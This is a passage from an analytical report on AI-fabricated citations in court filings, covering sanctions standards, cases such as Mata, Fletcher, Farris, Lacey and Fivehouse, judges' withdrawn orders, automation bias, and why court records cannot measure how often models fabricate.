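| Bad faith | The lawyer knew the material was false, or deliberately avoided finding out | The judge, including on their own initiative | The same penalties, often heavier |
| Breach of ethics rules | Varies: incompetence needs no intent, while lying to a court generally requires knowledge | The body that disciplines lawyers | A reprimand, suspension or loss of the licence |

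*Mata* shows how the tests for malpractice, court sanctions and ethics violations differ. To win a malpractice claim, Roberto Mata would have had to show that proper research would have got him a better result. That would have been difficult because he had sued after the two-year limit and may have had no winning argument. For sanctions, sloppy research alone would have made Schwartz's inquiry objectively unreasonable, and his conscious avoidance made it bad faith. The New York ethics rule on candour, which forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law or leave one uncorrected, could also have applied, but enforcing it is mainly up to disciplinary authorities.

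The required degree of fault can depend on who starts the sanctions process. If the other side asks for a Rule 11 sanction, it must first give the lawyer 21 days to avoid it by withdrawing or correcting the paper. If the lawyer does neither, the court can sanction them for failing to make a reasonable inquiry, even if the mistake was honest. When a judge acts alone, the lawyer does not get those 21 days, and the same judge makes the accusation, finds the facts and decides the sanction. The Second Circuit therefore requires bad faith in such cases, a rule that bound Castel. The rule is also meant to keep lawyers from becoming afraid to argue boldly for their clients.

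Federal courts disagree about whether a judge must find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer without a request from the other side. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, declined to require it in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), so judges there can sanction serious carelessness on their own initiative. Appeals courts acting under Rule 46(c) also have more discretion, because "conduct unbecoming" can include an egregious misjudgment. A lawyer who files the same unread brief might therefore be fined in one court and only warned in another.

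The bad-faith requirement protects lawyers, but it also makes the hearing about the lawyer's state of mind. A judge deciding whether Schwartz suspected the truth in April will focus on what he read, searched for and told his colleagues, and evidence about the program matters only if it helps show what he knew.

The bad-faith requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. LoDuca signed the first brief without any inquiry, and on Castel's view of that conduct, anyone who files AI output without opening a single case risks a finding of bad faith. The lawyers' firm rejected the finding. In a statement carried by ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, it said it had made "a good-faith mistake in failing to believe" that technology could make up cases.

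In England, heavier penalties require more serious fault. A judge can make a lawyer pay the other side's wasted costs if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, so carelessness can be enough. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison and requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Perverting the course of justice carries up to life in prison and requires an intention to interfere with justice. Sharp mentioned one barrister who had gone to prison for 12 months over a fake authority in a case that did not involve AI.

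Sharp found that Hussain was careless but not in contempt, because he had not realised that the citations were false. One was to a ruling that Mrs Justice Dias, the judge receiving it, had never given, so a deliberate attempt to deceive her with it would have been bound to fail. The housing case that Sharp decided at the same time was harder. The barrister Sarah Forey had cited five cases that did not exist, denied using AI to prepare her claim and could not say where the cases came from. Sharp thought that Forey had either invented them on purpose or used AI and then lied about it, and that either would be contempt.

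The court nevertheless chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was very junior and there were doubts about her supervision. It did refer her to her regulator. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each, without deciding whether she had used AI.

### What the judges asked in *Fletcher* and *Farris*

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal court in Texas ordered Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 in fees for suing over a credit report without investigating first. On appeal, Heather Hersh, of the same firm, signed the reply brief. The Fifth Circuit set aside the order against Jaffer in January 2026, but by then its judges had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in Hersh's brief. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists them all. Several of the fabricated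 quotations concern the rules on sanctions that the brief was about, including two sentences on Rule 11 that it attributed to the Supreme Court. The brief also claimed that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion on Jaffer's side, when one of the defendants had.

The court ordered Hersh to explain "whether and how she verified the accuracy" of what she had written. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and asked when she had learned of the errors, which public versions she meant, whether she had used AI, how she had checked the citations, how those sources could have got facts about the case itself wrong, and how summaries of the cases had produced false quotations.

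Hersh said she had learned of the errors from the court's order, and the judges accepted that. She named six sources. The judges checked the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Google Scholar has no summaries. Casetext and vLex were generative AI products, according to the opinion, so calling them public versions of the cases was misleading. Hersh now admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not find this credible either. Because she described no steps to verify the brief's factual assertions, they concluded that she had taken none.

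They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2025, a judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly and warned her that similar conduct would probably lead to a financial penalty.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted his mistake in his first reply. He was court-appointed counsel for John Farris, who had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing the longer sentence he received for having a leadership role. The judges became suspicious because the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product that Thomson Reuters offers with Westlaw. The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, two real decisions and the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines.

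The brief also misstated what the two decisions held. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed a longer sentence of this kind, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant on how to count the participants in a crime, which had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The *Anthony* defendant had conceded that he directed others.

The court ordered Howe to supply copies of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis and to explain the discrepancies. He also had to say who wrote the briefs, whether anyone had used generative AI to draft them, how the citations had been checked, and whether he had used AI in the lower court. Howe replied that a staff member had uploaded documents from the case to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then worked on the file for six hours. He did the same for the reply brief. He was unfamiliar with the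 program, which his office had acquired in August 2025. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, and he accepted full responsibility.

The judges thanked Howe for his candour but denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to their chief judge to consider discipline, with copies to the Kentucky bar and the trial court. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. Howe's answer about his staff counted against him, because the judges held that he or another lawyer should have supervised the AI's draft.

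Neither case raised the questions of how often the product misquotes decisions, what its maker knew, or what the maker had told customers, and the judges could decide on discipline without answering them. Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*, considered hallucinations old news in general but highlighted *Farris* because it involved a major AI program. The Sixth Circuit said little about that program's performance beyond the errors in the brief. Any claim against Thomson Reuters would need a separate lawsuit.

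### How the software's faults count against the lawyer

The judges in both appeals cited the unreliability of AI as a reason the lawyers should have been more careful. Elrod wrote that the hallucination problem has "no end in sight" because it comes from the way AI programs are trained and built. She cited OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), although that article argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Elrod also quoted the law professor Jane Bambauer's view that errors become "all the more insidious and harder to guard against" as models improve, and observed that false quotations from real cases now often replace entirely fake cases.

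She concluded from this and years of publicity that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". The defence the *Mata* firm gave in 2023 would therefore fail in her court, even if a lawyer sincerely believed it.

The Sixth Circuit extended the same reasoning to specialist products. Howe had used software from an established legal publisher, but the judges held that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", citing a Stanford study that found false answers in leading legal research tools. The study would have been useful evidence for Howe if he could have sued over the tool's defects, but in the sanctions case it helped to show that he should have known better.

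In *Ayinde*, Sharp went further, writing that freely available tools such as ChatGPT are "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". She added in a footnote that their false output is "a result of their operational design". She concluded that lawyers have a professional duty to check the results against official databases or reputable publishers, though her point about design could also be an argument for designing the tools better.

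Sharp also disagreed with a tax tribunal that had suggested several ways to reduce the danger, including asking the tool not to answer if it is unsure. She did not think that this would materially reduce the risk, and called checking "the critical safeguard". Her judgment lists cases in which people had filed false material, but it includes no test of how a tool behaves with and without such an instruction. Her advice to lawyers is sound whatever such a test would find, but her view of the software is an opinion, and neither OpenAI nor any other developer was a party that could dispute it.

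It is less clear how far general knowledge of a risk should count as bad faith. Conscious avoidance requires being aware of a high probability that something is false. Suppose a tool invents one citation in twenty and the errors are independent. A lawyer who knows this still has good reason to think any particular citation is genuine, but a brief with twenty unchecked citations has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one fake. Whether the lawyer acted in bad faith then depends on whether the judge considers each citation separately or the brief as a whole.

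Schwartz's case was easier because he had searched for a particular decision and failed to find it. Neither appeals court had to resolve the harder question, because Hersh had misled the judges about her sources and the measures against Howe did not depend on a finding of bad faith.

Every study or news story about AI hallucinations makes it harder for a lawyer to claim to be surprised by false output. The same publicity puts no pressure on the developer in a sanctions proceeding, although it might in a suit against the company. A more reliable tool would not help the lawyer much, since under *Park* lawyers must still read the authorities they cite.

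### Rules written with AI in mind

Professional bodies and courts have mostly restated lawyers' existing duties. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion applies the association's model rules to lawyers' use of these tools, covering competence, confidentiality, honesty to courts, supervision and fees. It is advisory because the states license and discipline lawyers, but the Sixth Circuit cited it in *Farris* as evidence that the risks were well documented.

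The opinion is more flexible than *Park* in one respect, because it lets the amount of checking required of a competent lawyer vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer might review a routine internal summary less closely than a brief. For court filings, the opinion expects lawyers to review the output, including the citations, and correct errors. A more reliable tool can therefore reduce the checking needed for internal work, but not by much for court filings, where sanctions arise.

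After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. It received 13 comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of whom thought that Rule 11 and its appellate counterpart already covered the problem. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

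Elrod defended that choice in *Fletcher* by saying that existing rules had seemed sufficient to deter misconduct with AI. In the same opinion she reported that the problem was getting worse, and that Charlotin's list included 239 American cases involving lawyers. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless "sufficient" means only that judges already have the powers they need to punish. An AI certificate might have prompted some lawyers to check their work when filing, but others would have signed it without thinking, as they did the brief. Hersh did not mention AI even when the court asked her how the errors had arisen, so a certificate probably would not have stopped her.

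Some judges have issued their own instructions. In November 2025, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York told lawyers that they could use ChatGPT and similar tools but must verify all cited sources, and that failing to review AI-assisted work with due care might violate Rule 11. In England, Sharp found that guidance alone had not been enough and called on managing partners, heads of barristers' chambers and regulators to take practical measures. Courts could ask in later cases whether those leaders had done so. Her approach spreads responsibility more widely than most American orders do, but keeps it within the legal profession.

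In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The quoted requirement does not mention AI, so a Florida judge who finds a false citation should not need to establish whether a program produced it, or which one. This helps in cases like Forey's, where the lawyer denies using a chatbot and the judge cannot tell whether that is true.

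## Is carelessness a sufficient explanation?

A judge can sanction a lawyer for not reading a cited case without deciding why the citation was false. Many commentators go further and treat the lawyer's failure to read as the whole explanation for the false citation. Others reply that the software makes errors people are bad at catching, and that blaming the user lets the software's makers avoid awkward questions.

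### The case against the lawyer

*It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer*, an essay in LLRX, an online journal about legal research, gives the fullest version of the first view. In the typical case, it says, "a lawyer signed and submitted a document they had not read." The essay compares the lawyer to a doctor who countersigns a laboratory result without looking at it, and to an engineer who stamps drawings without checking them. Because both had the duty and the means to verify the work, the essay considers the tool that produced it "beside the point". On this view, the word "hallucination" mainly helps lawyers, because it makes an ordinary lapse sound technical and beyond their control.

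Before ChatGPT existed, lawyers already cited cases they had not read. A former clerk to a federal trial judge, writing in the Open Legal Blog Archive, recalls looking up the decisions cited in lawyers' briefs and finding real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. The clerk argues that AI just automated fake citation, which already existed. Courts had sometimes punished related lapses. LLRX cites *Deters v. Davis*, in which a federal court in Kentucky held in 2011 that a lawyer can break Rule 11 merely by failing to use a citator, a tool that shows whether a decision is still good law.

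Checking citations is also a small burden compared with the penalty for getting caught. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a ten-page brief contained 27 legal citations, according to the 2025 sanctions order from the US District Court for the Central District of California. At five minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in two and a quarter hours. The two law firms involved had to pay $31,100. Five minutes is enough to find a case and search it for a quotation, but working out whether a long opinion supports a point can take much longer.

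Lawyers had also been warned. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) likens AI output to a junior colleague's work, much as Sharp did in *Ayinde*. Calvert had first made the comparison more than three years earlier, and returned to the subject in January 2024 and May 2025. At the start of 2026, the institute's technology scholars predicted that an American lawyer would need the same reminder that year. In April, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with invented citations.

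These arguments show that the lawyers were at fault, but if lawyers have always cited unread cases, that habit alone cannot explain why American decisions about false AI material rose from 11 in 2023 to 524 in 2025. A lawyer who cited an unread case in 2015 probably copied a real one from a textbook or an old brief. The irrelevant cases that the former clerk remembers all existed. A lawyer who takes the same shortcut with a chatbot can cite a case that no court ever decided. LLRX's comparison with the doctor has a similar weakness, because a laboratory that made up its results would be responsible for them even if the doctor should have noticed.

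*New Panic Over Old Mistakes*, an April 2026 column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, uses the same history to question the sanctions. Law firms have long reused old documents without updating them. Some cases are routinely cited for points they do not make, and wrong citations are so common that legal publishers have policies for handling them. The columnist wonders whether judges punish the AI version of these mistakes partly because using AI feels like cheating. He or she accepts that lawyers should understand their tools, but considers it unfair to penalise people without lawyers, and argues that AI has changed how fast errors spread but not their type. That seems to understate the change, because a reader who looks up an outdated or misread citation at least finds a decision and can see what is wrong with the citation.

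### Why false text gets past people

The same column explains well why the errors get through. In the past, when someone was careless with a word processor or a thesaurus, the document looked careless and readers knew to be suspicious. With AI, someone who knows little can produce text that looks professional. The columnist also reports Matthew Waddington's suggestion that people are used to fixed, predictable results from computers and have to adjust to programs whose output varies.

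Even experienced readers have trouble spotting fabrications. Michael Wilner, the retired magistrate judge who handled the disputed issue in *Lacey*, wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the brief's authorities, and he discovered that some did not exist only when he looked them up. He also wrote that the invented material was not far wrong about the law. In a North Carolina case, discussed below, the judge likewise found a government lawyer's legal arguments valid although the quotations supporting them were fabricated. A reader who considers only whether such a brief sounds like the law will miss the error, because finding it requires comparing each quotation with its source.

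People also tend to check less carefully when a machine has already checked, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students did a simulated flying task that required them to watch a set of gauges while attending to other things. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events on the gauges and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

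The researchers then made the aid fail. Sometimes it gave no alert when a gauge showed a problem, and sometimes it recommended a step that the gauges contradicted. Students with the aid missed about two in five of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid missed hardly any of them. When the aid recommended a wrong step, students followed it more often than not, even though the correct information was in front of them. Both groups had the same gauges and the same task, so it is hard to attribute the difference to laziness. A usually reliable aid made students worse at a check they could otherwise do well.

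*Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives some support to the courts' decision to hold lawyers responsible. Students made fewer of these errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Neither experiment involved lawyers, and a student at a simulator has seconds to react, while a lawyer usually has days. Automation bias could be weaker in someone checking a brief, or fear of a judge could reduce it further.

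Still, the *Lacey* record shows that knowing about the risk may not be enough. Trent Copeland, the lawyer whose research caused the trouble, swore that he had already read the California State Bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check his sources. He was also preparing for a trial due to start on the day the brief was filed. Ignorance of how language models work, which LLRX blames for much of the problem, may explain many lawyers' mistakes but does not explain Copeland's.

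The former law clerk found irrelevant citations more often in briefs from lawyers with less institutional support, which fits Pfefferkorn's explanation of why a large share of the American cases involve small practices. The clerk's account is one person's memory and includes no numbers, but it suggests that carelessness depends partly on staffing.

It is harder to say how much marketing contributed. LLRX, though severe on lawyers, says that companies sell some legal AI products "aggressively" to firms whose leaders cannot judge them. Products made for lawyers have produced false authority. In *Hussein v Canada*, described in Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, the lawyer had used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration and refugee practitioners, which invented two cases and cited a real one for the wrong point. According to the law firm Ropes &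 Gray, Judge Mehta called it "reckless" for a lawyer to rely solely on Protégé, a LexisNexis AI product, without checking its output. It would be natural for lawyers to trust such tools more than a general chatbot, but Copeland, who had used CoCounsel after a training session at his firm, did not claim that any advertisement had misled him.

*The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), an opinion piece in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*, makes the most direct case against the companies. Between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions. They found or presumed that AI was the cause in 102 of those decisions. The piece says that every response had been aimed at the people who used the software, and that "none of it has slowed the curve". As with the American totals, the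 rise does not prove that those responses failed.

The article is more convincing about who filed the false citations. In 113 of the 138 decisions, that person had no lawyer. Carelessness means taking less care than one could reasonably expect. Someone with no legal training who has never heard that a program can invent a court decision has little reason to check a tidy list of cases. Elrod's argument that ignorance is no longer an excuse works for lawyers, but much less well for everyone else.

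### Two judges and two unfinished drafts

On 25 June 2025, Slaw's *Straight Up Made Up* could cite no reported decision in which a judge had inadvertently relied on a fictitious authority. Five days later, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in *CorMedix*, in which investors claimed that a company had lied about one of its drugs. The opinion attributed a nonexistent quotation to *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* and cited a New York decision that could not be found, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*. Plaintiffs suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, later cited the opinion as authority for their own case.

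On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can hear the dispute properly. The order referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected with the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. Lawyers in the two cases pointed out the errors, and both judges withdrew their orders. They first called the mistakes clerical, as Above the Law's *Judges Admit the Obvious, Concede AI Used for Hallucinated Opinions* (2025) recounts, perhaps to protect their staff.

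The judges confirmed in October that their staff had used AI, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His chambers had a rule against this, but he had told his staff about it only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but both judges wrote that someone had put an early draft on the court's docket before that review. Neals called this "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight".

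If these accounts are right, the check that keeps unfinished drafts from being issued as court orders failed, and nobody had looked at the false quotations and decided to trust them. But neither letter identifies who released the draft or says whether the judge had read it, and nobody questioned the judges under oath. Bruce Green, an ethics professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, said that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of error as lawyers. Grassley commended the two judges for admitting their mistakes. But in a later speech (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*), he said it did not matter whether an intern or a clerk was to blame, just as a lawyer cannot escape responsibility by blaming a paralegal.

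The remedies all concerned people and procedures. Neals put his ban in writing. Wingate had a second clerk review every draft and attach printed copies of the cited cases. A letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) describes interim guidance that the federal courts issued on 31 July, after both faulty orders. The guidance recommended that users independently verify all AI output.

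### A real article with a false title

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its use of song lyrics. In 2025 the publishers asked Anthropic to hand over 25 million records of Claude's conversations, and Anthropic offered one million. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supported the lower figure with a statement about sample sizes that cited a statistics journal.

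Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, gave Claude the correct link to a real article and asked it to format the citation, as she explained in her declaration for Latham & Watkins (2025). Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the incorrect citation to "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. Claude also changed the wording of other citations. The lawyers had checked the citations by hand but missed these errors.

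In their reply, the publishers said the filing gave false information about at least three sources and broke a judge's standing order (Concord Music, 2025). Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck out part of Chen's statement and found that the error undermined its overall credibility, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). She ordered Anthropic to produce five million records.

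The Latham citation was to an academic article, not a court decision, but it is a problem for the view that lawyers need only read what they cite. LLRX describes the citation problem as "specific to one use case", asking a language model for authorities as if it were a research database. Latham's lawyers, however, had already found a genuine source, and the software introduced the error during what looked like clerical work. Fortune (2025) reported that the volume and page numbers were also correct, so anyone who followed the link would have reached the right article. A checker could easily do this and move on without comparing the title. The lawyers did check the citation, but inadequately.

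### The government lawyer

*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, fits the carelessness account much better. Rudy Renfer was an Assistant United States Attorney who had practised for 30 years, 17 of them in that office. In December 2025 he filed a brief, drafted with an AI tool, for the Department of Defense in a dispute over the medicines its health programme covers. The judge's order lists invented quotations and holdings attributed to three real appeals court decisions. One citation referred to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

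After the plaintiff noticed the false passages, Renfer told the court that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. He did not mention AI. At a hearing in March 2026, he read out an apology that still did not mention it, and he admitted using AI only when Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers took him through the passages one by one. Renfer said that on 22 December he had saved another document over his original draft and panicked. The judge did not believe him, partly because Renfer had filed the brief on 23 December, a week before it was due.

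The tool fabricated the text, and Renfer skipped the only check, although he had a week to do it. Nobody else in the office seems to have reviewed the brief, which his assistant filed on his instructions. Six days before the hearing, the US Attorney told his staff to verify every quotation "with your eyes" in the source. Renfer lost his job, and Numbers publicly reprimanded him.

Numbers held that Renfer had acted knowingly and intentionally, which is more than carelessness. One of his reasons was that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their acts, and that by now it is foreseeable that AI tools will fabricate legal authority. Seven months before this ruling, Judge Neals had called his own experience with an intern's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable". Numbers cited a provision in a leading summary of American tort law, but under that provision a person intends a result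 only if they want it or believe it is substantially certain. Acting despite a foreseen risk is usually only negligence. Renfer's repeated failure to tell the court about the AI better supports the finding.

### Two firms and no citation check

Lack of support does not explain the errors in *Lacey*. The plaintiff's lawyers came from Ellis George and from K&L Gates, a large international firm. Copeland, at Ellis George, prepared an outline with three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool and Google's Gemini) and emailed it to K&L Gates without saying he had used AI. About nine of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Copeland could not tell whether one of the tools had made the errors or he had copied its results incorrectly, so the record does not establish that any particular product was at fault.

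Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He swore that he had never used AI in his legal research and had checked the cases he found. But he assumed that the cases in Copeland's outline had already been checked, because he used to work at Ellis George and respected its standards. A K&L Gates partner assumed that the final stage would include a proper citation check. Ellis George handled that stage, and Copeland assumed that someone had done the check.

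K&L Gates had restricted its lawyers' access to CoCounsel until they had specific training, but this did not address AI material that arrived from another firm. Warnings about trusting chatbots would not have helped Vahedy much either, since his mistake was to trust a senior colleague and he did not know he was relying on a chatbot.

When Wilner asked about two citations he could not verify, the lawyers removed them and sent him a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He found that the two firms' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", threw out the briefs and refused the plaintiff's requests on the disputed issue. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual lawyer. Having more people work on a brief helps only if one of them is clearly responsible for checking it.

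### Are the lawyers taking the blame for the machine?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes situations in which blame for an automated system's failure wrongly falls on the nearest human, who had only limited control over the system. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the person's disgrace protects the technology's reputation.

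One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared closed because a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread what was happening and took much of the blame, though they had to act quickly and their instruments were part of the system that had failed.

A lawyer with a chatbot is usually in a much better position. Schwartz could not stop ChatGPT from inventing *Varghese*, but he had complete control over whether to cite it. After the other side's warning, he also had weeks to check records that were independent of ChatGPT. The same is true of Renfer. Neither had the limited control that Elish's idea requires, so it would be wrong to treat their punishment as a mistake about who was responsible.

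The idea fits some of the other people better. Self-represented litigants can in principle access court records, but often don't know they need to check them. Junior staff may have to use a tool their employer chose and finish drafts faster because it is supposed to save time. Vahedy had less information than Copeland, although he could still have looked up the cases. Wilner's decision not to punish individuals spared Vahedy the worst of the blame.

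Elish's point about protecting the technology is separate from whether the human deserved blame. A court can be right to punish a lawyer who had every chance to check, and the publicity can still leave people thinking that nothing was wrong with the software. LLRX's phrase "beside the point" partly encourages that impression. It is correct about the lawyer's duty, but a reader could easily take it as a judgment on the product.

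### One false citation, two causes

An AI-fabricated citation reaches a court only if the model fabricates it and the people who handle it fail to catch it. Both are therefore causes in the ordinary sense, and proving one does not disprove the other. Since both are necessary, it makes little sense to divide responsibility between the lawyer and the software by percentage.

More than one person can also fail to check a citation. In *Lacey*, a check by either firm would have caught the problem. The other side and the judge may still catch a false citation before it affects a decision, but Numbers pointed out that some judges lack the time to verify everything and some clients cannot afford a lawyer who will examine the opponent's cases closely. In *CorMedix*, the false material got into the ruling.

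Carelessness is enough to justify many of the sanctions, but it does not fully explain the false citations, because a model also had to fabricate them. Suppose that one in ten AI-drafted briefs contains a fabrication and that one in five of those goes unchecked. Two in every hundred AI-drafted briefs will then reach a court with false citations. Halving either the number of fabrications or the number of missed checks would reduce this to one.

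In practice the two rates probably affect each other. If a better model cut fabrications to one brief in fifty, lawyers would see fewer errors and might become less careful, as the automation-bias experiment suggests. If they then failed to check half of the faulty briefs, one brief in a hundred would still reach a court with a false citation. False filings would fall only by half, even though the model produced faulty briefs a fifth as often.

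## What do the court cases show about how reliable the models are?

A court decision about a false citation shows that a program wrote false text at least once and that nobody caught it before filing. It does not show how often the program gets citations right. Charlotin's list doesn't show this either, because it includes only cases with an actual or suspected error.

### The missing denominator

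Court records can't show how often AI fabricates citations. That rate is the number of false citations AI produced divided by all the citations it produced, and the records include only some of the false ones and no count of the total. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI, how many false citations they removed before filing, or how many neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

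An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with each of two tools.

| (All numbers invented) | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a fabricated citation | 20% (20,000) | 2% (2,000) |
| Share of those drafts that lawyers catch and correct | 98% | 80% |
| False filings that reach a court | 400 | 400 |
| Court decisions, if courts notice half | 200 | 200 |

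Two tools could look equally reliable when compared by their court cases, even if one fabricates citations ten times as often as the other. This is plausible because people have more reason to check a program they have often seen fail, and so may catch more of its fabrications before filing.

A low count can mislead just as badly. If American lawyers had made a million AI-assisted filings since 2023 (another invented number), the 587 decisions about lawyers that Vaquill counted would equal about 0.06 per cent of them. A company could not conclude from this that its model is right 99.94 per cent of the time, because lawyers would have corrected many of the model's errors before filing and courts would have missed others.

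Even the number of court decisions is uncertain. In early June 2026, according to the UNC Law Library, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, while LexisNexis had attached its warning about fabricated citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw its own to 797. Their federal counts were similar, between 645 and 720, but for state courts Charlotin had about 340 cases, LexisNexis 216 and Westlaw 152. The librarian who compared the three found it "somewhat chilling" that they show only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

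### Which tools do the orders name?

Most court orders do not identify the program that wrote the false text. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in 34 of her 114 cases. When Vaquill went through Charlotin's data on 12 October 2026, it found a named tool in 117 of the 587 American entries about lawyers, or about one in five. Most of the others listed the tool only as "Implied" (321) or "Unidentified" (145).

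| Tool | Pfefferkorn: 34 cases to October 2025 | Vaquill: 117 entries to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | about 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 3 |
| Products sold to lawyers | at least 10 | roughly 30 to 40 |

Some cases involve more than one tool, so the columns do not add up exactly.

ChatGPT appears in about half of the cases that name a tool, but that does not make it the least reliable, because it is probably also the tool that people use most. Half of the cases would suggest that ChatGPT was more reliable than the other tools if lawyers did 80 per cent of their AI drafting with it, but less reliable if they did only 20 per cent.

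The cases that name a tool are not a random sample either. A judge usually learns the name from the lawyer, who may prefer to say they trusted a respected legal publisher, or may not name a tool at all. In *Farris*, the first sign that the lawyer had used CoCounsel was a file name. Still, the table shows that products built for lawyers have also been involved in filings that cited false authority.

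A tool's name also may not identify the model used. "ChatGPT" referred to a GPT-3.5 model in early 2023 and has referred to a series of quite different models since. Of the 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, three have a named tool, and only one of those includes a model version, ChatGPT-4o, which a self-represented litigant in Michigan had used to write a "Legal Analysis Report".

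Charlotin's table has no column for the prompt, or for whether the program could search the web or a legal database, though both can affect the result. *Mata* is unusually informative because Schwartz attached the record of his session. He asked for cases that supported a conclusion he had already chosen, which made ChatGPT less likely to say that there were none. A model that can search may find a real decision where a model working from memory would have to guess.

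### What would a useful incident report contain?

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Its entry on *Farris*, *Incident 1572* (2026), differs from the court's account by listing Thomson Reuters as an alleged developer of the system. The entry lists Steven Howe, the lawyer, as the person who deployed the system, and includes his client and the Sixth Circuit among those harmed. Charlotin's table has a column for the party who used AI but none for the company that made it.

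The entry therefore connects the company to the case but adds no evidence about the product. Its only source is a blog post that excerpts the court's opinion. The entry does not identify the model behind CoCounsel or give the instructions that Howe's staff member used. An engineer at another company could not use it to reproduce the error, and a lawyer choosing a product could not tell whether the error was typical.

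To reproduce the error, the engineer would need the product and model version, the date, the uploaded documents, the exact instructions, and the databases that the program could search. The engineer would also need the original, unedited output. In *Lacey*, Copeland could not say whether his tools had made the errors or he had copied their results incorrectly, and a saved copy of that output might have settled the question. The engineer could then run the same task 20 or 100 times to see how often a false quotation appeared.

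Some of this material would be confidential because it could reveal a client's facts or a lawyer's strategy. But a judge can ask for it without publishing all of it, and the product name, version and settings are rarely sensitive. The company could also supply the number of briefs customers had drafted with the same feature, which no court can find in a lawyer's files.

### The early tests of chatbots

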